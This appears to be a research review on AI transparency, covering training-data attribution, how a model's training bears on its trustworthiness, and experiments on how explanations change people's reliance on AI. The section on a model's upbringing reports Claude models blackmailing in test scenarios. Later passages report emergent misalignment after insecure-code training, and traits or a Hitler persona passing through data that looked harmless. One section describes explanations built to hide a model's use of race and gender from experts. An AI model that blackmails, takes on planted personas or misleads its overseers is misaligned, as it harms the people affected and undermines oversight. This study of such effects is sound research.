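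Low scores can come partly from noise in the test. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* that retraining on the same data gives different results because of random choices during training. For one image classifier, the variance from this noise was typically more than three times the variance from changing the data. By their formula, even a perfect method would score only about 0.77 there if researchers averaged five retrainings for each portion of data. The noise was much smaller for GPT-2, where a perfect method would score about 0.85 with a single retraining, so noise alone doesn't explain scores as low as 0.18.

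Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the highest-ranked sentences are the relevant ones. They removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and trained a second model on the rest. For the facts that only the first model had learned, they then ranked sentences by influence. At most 35% of the top ten sentences contained both halves. With one method and a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one half. Some of these may still have helped, for instance by making "Warsaw" a more likely answer in general.

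The removal itself had a surprisingly small effect. The first Wikipedia model correctly recalled about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its data supported well, and the second still recalled roughly 400 of those. When a model learns a fact from many sentences together, removing any one of them may change nothing.

Some of the estimates also fail when many documents repeat the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts so that they knew the true source of each. When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the sources, but with 50 documents per fact it found less than 10%. Documents that merely resembled the question reduced its success rate to almost zero. Simple word matching did well throughout because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

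Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the usual measure of error. If a model already gives a word 99% probability, the word's gradient under this measure is 1% of its gradient under log-odds, a related measure. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute little. Switching to log-odds and scoring only the most relevant words in each document raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

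For now, a high influence score on a large model is a reason to investigate a document. Retraining the model without high-scoring documents can confirm that they influenced it. When Quirke and colleagues did this for a model's knowledge of biosecurity, removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores raised the model's error by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This is strong evidence that the removed text mattered as a whole, but not that any one passage did.

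### A model's upbringing

We sometimes judge people partly by their upbringing. It helps us guess how they will behave in new situations, and whether they behave well out of conviction or because someone drilled them. Knowing how a model was trained can help us answer the same questions about the model.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios much like their tests. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, it fell to about 3%. Anthropic also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score therefore deserves less weight, because the model had trained on scenarios like those in the test.

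Researchers can also retrain a model with one thing changed, whereas nobody can repeat a child's upbringing. But people have long experience of how children turn out and very little of how models do. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) raises the possibility that models acquire bad tendencies just from being trained on discussions of AI misbehaviour. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, gives stranger examples in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. A model trained on about 200 outdated bird names answered as if it were living in the 19th century. Another model, trained to write insecure code for unsuspecting users, praised Nazis and gave malicious advice. This second effect mostly disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class.

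A person's upbringing is evidence of their trustworthiness rather than part of it, since someone with a terrible childhood can be entirely trustworthy. The same seems true of a model's training. If training rewarded a chatbot for keeping users online even when that was bad for them, that is a reason to distrust it even if it has not yet done anything wrong. A model with admirable training data still needs testing, because nobody can yet reliably predict what character the data will produce.

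### Traits that pass through clean data

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a reason for caution about relying on data screening to give a model good dispositions. As Evans, one of the researchers, describes the experiment, a "teacher" model that preferred owls continued thousands of number sequences. The researchers removed any sequences that might be associated with owls and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then preferred owls about 60% of the time.

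The student picked up the teacher's preference when both came from the same starting model. Numbers written by a GPT model did not pass the preference on to a Llama model, so they probably contain no hidden meaning for a careful reader to find. Evans suggests that giving a model a preference for owls also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same weights can learn to copy those numbers by changing in the same way, and so picks up the preference too.

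Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile in open models. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the weights (a LoRA), but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student trained under its usual introductory prompt named wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt but in 12.9% with no prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. An auditor could therefore miss a trait by testing with the wrong prompt. The LoRA explanation may not cover the results of Cloud and colleagues, who found the effect most consistently through OpenAI's training service, whose methods are secret.

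Training data can also pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, because documents that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Evans and his colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music, without naming him. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. A filter that checked each fact separately could easily have found nothing wrong.

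If a screen usually detects a certain kind of content, a clean result is evidence that few of the documents contain it. This is useful when the concern is specific content, such as test answers or someone's home address. It is much weaker evidence that a model trained on the documents has no bad dispositions. When another model wrote the data, a developer may learn more from knowing which model it was than from reading the text. If that model later turns out to have a hidden fault, the developer will know which models trained on its output to examine again.

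## Controlled experiments on how explanations change people's reliance

Most people who use AI see only an answer and perhaps an explanation, while developers can also search training data or read a model's activations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility (how coherent and understandable people find it) and its utility (whether it helps them achieve something). Utility matters most for someone deciding whether to follow an AI's advice, and measuring it requires experiments with people. In a typical experiment, people make a series of decisions with advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong. Some also see explanations, and researchers compare how the groups respond to right and wrong advice.

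### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to decide each case twice, before and after seeing the advice. If someone's first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on her own judgement, so these cases don't count. In a yes-or-no task, either the person or the AI is right in every remaining case, which gives two measures:

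$$\text{adoption} = \frac{\text{cases where she switched to right advice}}{\text{cases where she was first wrong and the advice was right}}$$

$$\text{resistance} = \frac{\text{cases where she kept her answer against wrong advice}}{\text{cases where she was first right and the advice was wrong}}$$

Researchers call the rate at which people adopt good AI advice relative AI reliance, and the rate at which they resist bad advice relative self-reliance. Both would ideally equal 1 (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*). Low adoption means people ignore good advice, and low resistance means they over-rely on the AI.

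Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI system about 150 X-rays. The AI is right about 100 of them and the doctor about 50. The hospital then adds an explanation to each piece of advice, and she reads a similar set of scans:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Wrong advice resisted | 35 of 50 (70%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
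| Correct final decisions | 95 of 150 (63%) | 105 of 150 (70%) |

Without explanations, the doctor followed the AI's advice 60% of the time when it was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. With explanations, she followed it 80% and 50% of the time. Both rates rose by 20 points, so she has become more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it is wrong. She now catches fewer of its mistakes, but if the hospital counted only correct decisions, it might conclude that the explanations help her catch them.

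Her accuracy improved only because the AI was right in most of their disagreements. If it had been right about 50 scans and wrong about 100, the same change in her behaviour would have reduced her correct decisions from 100 to 90. An explanation that improves results this year could therefore make them worse after the hospital buys new X-ray machines whose images the AI reads poorly.

Asking people for a first answer makes them think before they see the AI's advice, which may itself reduce overreliance. Many experiments skip this step and report only how often people follow right and wrong advice. These measures also depend on how each decision turned out, so a doctor who follows an AI's random error counts as overreliant even if nobody could have spotted the error and she had good reason to follow the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 overview of the measures, notes that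 there is still little research on whether they are valid across kinds of task.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half of the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw which words had influenced it most. With the highlighted words, adoption rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant result. Resistance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that people did not simply follow the AI more. They may be right, but their data are also consistent with a fall in resistance of about ten points, as large as the rise in adoption.

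### Explanations as a sign of competence

An explanation could affect reliance in at least three ways. People may take it as a sign that the AI is competent, and so follow both right and wrong advice more often, whatever the explanation contains. They may read it instead of checking the answer themselves. Or it may help them check the answer, in which case they should follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often.

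In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

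Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a real parallel to the doctor's case. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw verdicts from an AI that was right about 75% of the cars. Some people also saw a written explanation, some saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications, and some saw both the explanation and the separate verdicts.

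People who saw both additions followed right advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who saw only the overall verdict. But they rejected wrong advice only 35.4% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the verdict-only group. With the additions, the share of correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Always following the AI would have raised both groups' accuracy to 75%, but they would have caught none of its errors.

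The separate verdicts are an especially clear example of a display that persuades people without informing them. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was correct, but people followed the advice more when they saw the verdicts agree. Seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions. The written explanations had a milder effect. The rate at which people followed correct advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, and the rate at which they rejected wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

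In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples adopted correct advice more often than people who saw only which features mattered, but resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that people who trusted a system more also adopted more of its correct advice and resisted less of its wrong advice. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that trust caused either behavior.

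Some results don't fit this pattern. In two of the five earlier studies that Schemmer and colleagues list, explanations that showed which features mattered in a particular case improved reliance. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), explanations that gave a range of changes that would have altered the AI's output increased reliance only when people could see all the relevant facts about a case. If these explanations had worked purely as a sign of competence, hiding facts should not have mattered. But people relied on the AI so often when facts were hidden that there may have been little room for an increase.

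### Reasoning on display

Many chatbots now show users the model's written reasoning, or a summary of it, and people may take this text as a faithful record even when it isn't one.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested whether displayed reasoning affects people who know something the AI doesn't. Participants had one crucial piece of information and were told that the AI lacked it. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Agreement rose even though people should have been wary of advice that ignored a crucial fact, and the presence of reasoning seems to have mattered more than its length.

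In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, which they chose because people could follow them but probably not solve them. They recruited 25 high school graduates for each type of explanation. Each participant judged whether eight answers from a language model were correct. Four of the eight were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

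| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of correctness, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell right from wrong, but their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong answers, which brought overall accuracy to 60.4%, the same as with arguments on both sides. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points could well be due to chance. Arguments on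 both sides are promising, but a larger study would need to confirm that they help.

When participants said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and their judgements were right only 55.8% of the time. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% of answers and were right 66.7% of the time. Reasoning that people found clear seems to have reassured them too much. Confusing reasoning was a useful warning, because most of the answers that came with it were wrong. Developers might remove that warning if they made the reasoning clearer without improving the answers.

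People miss many errors in displayed reasoning even when researchers ask them directly to look for errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgement by an AI about a picture and a short text, with reasoning that was either sound or contained one planted error. People reported an error in 69.0% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66.3% where it included an invented detail, but in only 39.4% where it left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of cases with sound reasoning, so some of the apparent successes were probably guesses.

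The low rate at which people noticed missing steps matters because Park and colleagues found that omissions are the most common error in the reasoning such models produce on their own. To notice an omission, a reader must work out what should have been there, which is close to solving the problem herself. People reported fewer errors when the same reasoning had a confident tone, although their agreement with it and trust in it did not increase.

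People who agreed with the AI's judgement were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues suggest that agreement made people less critical, but spotting an error could also have given them a reason to disagree. If agreement does make people less critical, showing them the AI's reasoning would protect them least when they and the AI make the same mistake.

Long reasoning can also be too much to check. In a small study, *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to find errors in the reasoning described it as long, repetitive and badly organised. Some searched the web instead or compared the steps with what they already knew.

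### Explanations in place of checking

If people read explanations instead of thinking, an interface that forces them to think first should help. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people who had to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing an ingredient. Some versions of the interface made people choose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or click to ask for it. This technique, known as cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance compared with showing a suggestion and explanation straight away. People tended to like these versions less, though, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited most.

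The result suggests that the usual display gave people enough information to catch more errors, but that many weren't using it. The kind of thinking people are prompted to do also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes prompts meant to make people think critically about an AI's plan for a writing task. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was 52% without a prompt. One type of prompt raised this to 58%, but another, about the plan's assumptions, lowered it to 33%.

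Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, measured checking more directly. They gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. Participants could open two documents the AI had used, then choose to use its verdict or do more research. One group saw a written case for the verdict, another saw an account of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

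Of the people given no written explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who saw an argument for the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of its uncertainty. People who trusted the AI more also reported using the documents less. These results are good evidence that people sometimes rely on explanations instead of checking.

But the people who checked less did not clearly make worse decisions. Participants used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when they saw a case for the verdict, 32.1% when they saw an account of uncertainty, and 35.5% when they saw neither. These differences were not statistically significant. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations need not lead to overreliance when people can easily see the evidence. Some participants said they spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations.

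The experiment can't show how much the evidence protected people, because every group had access to it. Participants could also choose to do more research without having to do any, which made that choice unusually easy. A journalist with a deadline might use more of the AI's verdicts, especially if a good explanation made reading the documents seem unnecessary.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

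Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a way to combine these findings in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They suggest that people decide how much effort to spend on checking by weighing its costs against its benefits. In a simplified version, a person checks the AI's advice when

$$pL > c$$

Here $p$ is how likely she thinks it is that the advice is wrong, $L$ is how much she would lose from a mistake, and $c$ is the effort of checking. An explanation that sounds competent lowers $p$, so she checks less, while one that makes errors easy to see lowers $c$, so she checks more.

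"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports five studies in which 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with an AI's help. A hard maze takes a long time to solve alone, but if the AI draws its proposed path, people can quickly see whether it runs through a wall. In hard mazes, these explanations reduced overreliance, meaning that people followed the AI's wrong advice less often. They made little difference in easy mazes, where people could already check the answer easily, and explanations that were harder to understand were less useful. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more money for a right answer.

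*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) connects the disappointing results of many earlier experiments to the fact that explanations rarely let people verify the AI's answer. A path through a maze is an unusually good explanation, because people can use it to confirm the answer without knowing anything about the AI. But a doctor who sees a heat map highlight part of the lungs on an X-ray still has to decide whether that area shows pneumonia, which is the question she started with.

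Links to sources also make checking easier. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and explanations with 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional AI that the researchers made wrong half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. This helps explain why people who saw neither an explanation nor sources followed Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones.

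| What people saw with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations led people to follow both right and wrong answers more often. Links led them to follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often, as one would expect if links help people check answers. People who saw both an explanation and links followed wrong answers more often than people who saw only links, so the explanation seems to have removed much of the links' benefit.

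The explanations also reduced people's curiosity. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or links, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time, compared with 27.6% when it gave an explanation. The equation above would account for this if the explanation had lowered their estimate of $p$, but they may also have felt that reading it was a way of checking the answer.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked may have been more careful in general, so the difference doesn't show how much reading the sources helped. The links also led to real and mostly accurate pages. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give an answer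 little support, in which case a link serves only as another sign of competence.

People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time) than when it didn't (83.3%). Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. That error is easy to catch because readers can compare the two numbers without knowing anything about South America. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

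### Clinicians, data scientists and lawyers

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether experts, who know what a good reason looks like in their field, do better. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. An AI gave estimates for some patients, and about half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

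For some patients, the researchers used a deliberately biased AI. One version gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The biased systems' heat maps could highlight areas irrelevant to the disease, such as bones, which gave clinicians a chance to notice that something was wrong.

The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The ordinary AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, and still lowered it by 9.1 points with heat maps. The heat maps may have slightly reduced the harm from the biased AI, but the difference of about two points was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a small harm to a benefit of about seven points.

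Nearly all of these clinicians would have known that old bones are not a sign of pneumonia. They may have failed to act on this partly because about two-thirds of them were unaware that AI systems could be biased in this way. A heat map also takes a good deal of interpretation, because the clinician has to notice an odd patch, guess what the AI was responding to, and decide whether that makes this particular diagnosis wrong. A message that the AI diagnoses most patients over 80 with pneumonia would have been much easier to use, but someone would first have had to find the bias.

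Specialists who build AI systems also misuse explanation tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. They gave participants popular tools that show how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions, along with a dataset containing planted problems, such as missing ages filled in with the average. The tools could help users find these problems, but many participants accepted the charts at face value or made up explanations for odd results. Few of those surveyed could correctly describe what the charts showed.

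This is evidence that explanations can work as a sign of competence for experts as well as amateurs. The data scientists knew how models are built, but some trusted the tools largely because the tools were well known and publicly available. Their expertise may have made it easier to think of a plausible reason for a suspicious chart.

Experts are also vulnerable to explanations designed to mislead them. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for deciding which defendants to release on bail. It used race and gender, which their participants, who had training in law and criminal justice, considered unacceptable. The researchers then produced explanations that closely matched the model's decisions but replaced race and gender with correlated features. Participants were far more willing to trust the model when they saw one of these explanations than when they saw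 one that mentioned race and gender.

The experts reasoned well from what they saw, and their judgement would have been right if the explanation had been faithful. They needed someone with access to the model to check whether changing a defendant's race changed the decision, and better legal training would not have protected them without that check.

### Showing people the mechanism itself

Most of these experiments used highlighted features or text that a language model wrote to justify its answer. An older experiment gives reason to doubt that mechanistic evidence would work better, even though such evidence concerns what the model actually computes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula. Some saw only the formula's prediction, while others saw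 the formula itself, which multiplied two or eight facts about the flat by fixed numbers and added the results. The people who saw the formula therefore had a complete and faithful account of the mechanism.

People who saw the short formula could predict its output better than people who saw only its predictions. But seeing the formula did not clearly help them follow it when doing so would have improved their estimates. When the formula priced an unusual flat badly, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct the mistake. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from the flat's odd features. Understanding how a model works is evidently a different skill from noticing when it has failed.

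There is little direct evidence on how findings from inside language models affect people's reliance. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes an interface that shows ordinary users how a chatbot's background instructions affect its neural activations. People trusted the system more after using the visualisation but were no more confident that they could predict its behaviour. The paper presents this as a benefit, arguing that people gained trust from measurable evidence without an inflated sense of control, and that transparency can support informed consent.

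A less favourable reading is that people's extra trust may come from the impression that someone has examined the system scientifically. If they can't use a picture of activations to anticipate what a chatbot will do, it is unclear what the picture has given them reason to expect. As a loose analogy, Weisberg and colleagues found in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008) that adding irrelevant facts about the brain made bad psychological explanations more satisfying to students and other non-experts, though not to neuroscientists. That study measured satisfaction rather than reliance, and its explanations were about people, so it only suggests an effect to look for with chatbots.

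To test whether people use an interpretability finding or are only impressed by it, researchers could give different groups the same chatbot, with the same errors, but different displays of its activations. One group would see activations that reveal when the chatbot is likely to be wrong, and another would see equally impressive activations unrelated to its errors. If both displays increased trust but only the first made people more resistant to wrong advice, people would be using the finding as well as being impressed by it. If neither increased resistance, the finding might still help engineers repair the model.

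## Questionnaires and pooled studies of trust in explained systems

The experiments on reliance recorded what people did with an AI's advice. Many other studies ask people how much they trust the AI, usually with a questionnaire. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) describes a study in which people rated statements about an AI code reviewer, such as that it could do the task better than a novice. Trust scores were higher when the AI fully explained its comments than when it didn't. The explanations evidently improved people's opinion of the tool, but people who rate a tool highly may not follow its advice more often or more wisely.

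Single studies of this kind disagree, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses, which calculate an average result across many studies.

### The link between explanation and reported trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024. They found a correlation of 0.196 between the explainability of AI systems and people's trust in them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. A correlation of 1 would mean that trust rises in perfect step with explainability, and a correlation of 0 that the two have no such relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other:

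$$0.196^2 \approx 0.038$$

So explainability accounts for about 4% of the differences in trust. The rest must come from other things, such as how accurate the system is or what people already think of AI. An effect of this size can still be noticeable. If half the people in an experiment see explanations and the correlation is 0.196, a randomly chosen person from that half would report more trust than one from the other half about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

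The narrow confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about the average, and the individual studies varied far more. Atf and Lewis's test of heterogeneity attributes about 78% of the variation between studies to real differences rather than chance. Given their estimate of the spread, the true correlation in a new study could be anything from roughly zero to nearly 0.4.

Such wide variation is unsurprising, because the studies had little in common. The systems ranged from decision trees to deep neural networks, and the explanations included interactive dashboards, written accounts and charts. Sixty studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires. The other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, and Atf and Lewis don't explain how they calculated correlations from interviews. An average over all these studies is of little use to a hospital that wants to know how heat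 maps will affect its doctors' trust.

The correlation also does not show that explainability causes trust. When a study asks people to rate both a system's explanations and its trustworthiness, someone who likes the system may rate both highly. Atf and Lewis nevertheless conclude that explainability "does indeed bolster trust", which is plausible but goes beyond what a correlation can show.

A positive correlation between explanations and trust isn't clearly a good result either. Atf and Lewis quote Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who say that interpretable models may also create distrust, since they let users judge whether to trust them. If explanations let users judge this perfectly, they would raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones, and a meta-analysis that included both might find an average correlation near zero.

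### One word for several measurements

Researchers use "trust" for at least three things: what people say they feel, what they say they would do, and what they actually do. A doctor who reads X-rays with an AI's help shows how these differ from one another and from appropriate reliance:

| What researchers measure | What they might record about the doctor | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | She rates the software as dependable | Whether she acts on that opinion |
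| Intention to rely | She says she would follow it on the next scan | Whether she does |
| Reliance | She changes her diagnosis to match its advice | Whether the advice was right |
| Appropriate reliance | She follows right advice and rejects wrong advice | How she regards the software |

Researchers use the labels "trust" and "reliance" inconsistently, even for the same results. Warren and colleagues had participants in their fact-checking experiment fill in a standard scale of trusting beliefs and intentions, and they call the result "subjective trust". Sun reports identical statistics but calls the result "subjective reliance", because the scale essentially measures how far people feel they rely on the AI's output. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* instead treats people's reliance on the AI as "demonstrated trust".

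*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review published in April 2026, covers 22 papers that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported how accurate people's final decisions were, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Neither figure shows whether people could tell good advice from bad. Twenty of the papers also collected ratings, such as confidence, trust or usefulness. The review concludes that such ratings do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. People may report great trust in a system merely because it agrees with them, or distrust a system they have no choice but to use.

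Even the behavioural measures lack common names. Suppose the doctor misreads a scan, sees the AI's correct answer and changes her mind. The review describes three schemes for classifying this. It is appropriate reliance in one, correct AI reliance in another, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third, although most people would say she did the right thing.

Stated trust is somewhat related to behaviour. Warren and colleagues found that people with higher trust scores were more likely to follow the AI's advice. They also used its explanations slightly more (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence slightly less (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But trust scores account for only about 8% of the variation in how much people used the evidence, so they are a poor guide to whether a particular person will check.

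In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision, talked to an AI and then decided again. A questionnaire covered several dimensions of trust, but only trust in the AI's competence clearly predicted whether people relied on it, and that link was modest.

### What explanations do for people's decisions

Other meta-analyses combine measurements of how well people perform. They express each effect in standard deviations so that researchers can compare tasks scored in different ways. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means a gain of 5 percentage points.

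Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found nine articles with suitable data. People who received AI advice with explanations did much better than people who worked alone. Across 11 comparisons between people who saw explained advice and people who saw only the advice, the average effect of adding explanations was 0.07, or less than one percentage point in the example above. The confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so explanations might have helped a little, done nothing or done slight harm.

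Haag (2026) did a similar pooled analysis of 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. The average effect of adding explanations was 0.09 in the main comparison, which had 7,706 participants, and this time it was statistically significant. Haag also rated each study for flaws that could bias its result, such as unclear assignment of people to groups. The average effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. No type of explanation did clearly better than the others.

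*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments to find whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than the better of the people or the AI working alone. Explanations made no significant difference. The same researchers later built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images.

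| Meta-analysis | People with AI, compared with people alone | Adding explanations | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 0.59 | 0.07 | Not pooled |
| Haag, 2026 | 0.52 | 0.09 | Not pooled |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 | No significant difference | −0.23 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 | Larger gains over people alone | −0.35 |

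(In the first two rows, the AI in the first comparison always explained its advice.)

The comparisons that Schemmer and Haag pooled are better evidence about explanations than the newest result, from Vaccaro and colleagues, which looks like a reversal. Within each comparison that Schemmer and Haag pooled, people did the same task with the same AI. Vaccaro and colleagues instead compared experiments in which the AI gave explanations with other experiments in which it didn't, and the two groups may differ in many other ways, such as how good the AI was. They also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. The apparent reversal may still reflect a real improvement, since a language model can give explanations that a heat map can't, and few of the experiments that Schemmer and Haag pooled involved anything like a current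 chatbot.

The effects behind all of these averages vary widely. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect of explanations in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74. A designer therefore can't assume that explanations will help, but the meta-analyses don't show that a particular explanation, such as a path drawn through a maze, is useless.

In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest why people working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. In one set of experiments, an AI that was right 73% of the time helped people with two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone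 and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right, relying on an AI well depends partly on knowledge of the subject, which an explanation of the AI may not supply.

### Where reported trust and good judgement separate

The correlation that Atf and Lewis found corresponds to a rise in reported trust of about 0.4 standard deviations, if half the people see explanations and half don't. Haag's estimate for performance is 0.09. These figures suggest that explanations raise people's trust in an AI more than they improve people's decisions. The comparison is rough, because the two meta-analyses cover different studies and not all of the trust studies were experiments.

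Experiments that measured both trust and people's ability to notice the AI's errors are more convincing. Schemmer and colleagues describe one by Buçinca and colleagues in which people judged the fat content of meals from photographs. Some explanations stated a rule, and others showed similar examples. People trusted the rules more but noticed the AI's errors better with the examples, so a hospital that chose between the two with a satisfaction survey would have picked the one less helpful for catching errors.

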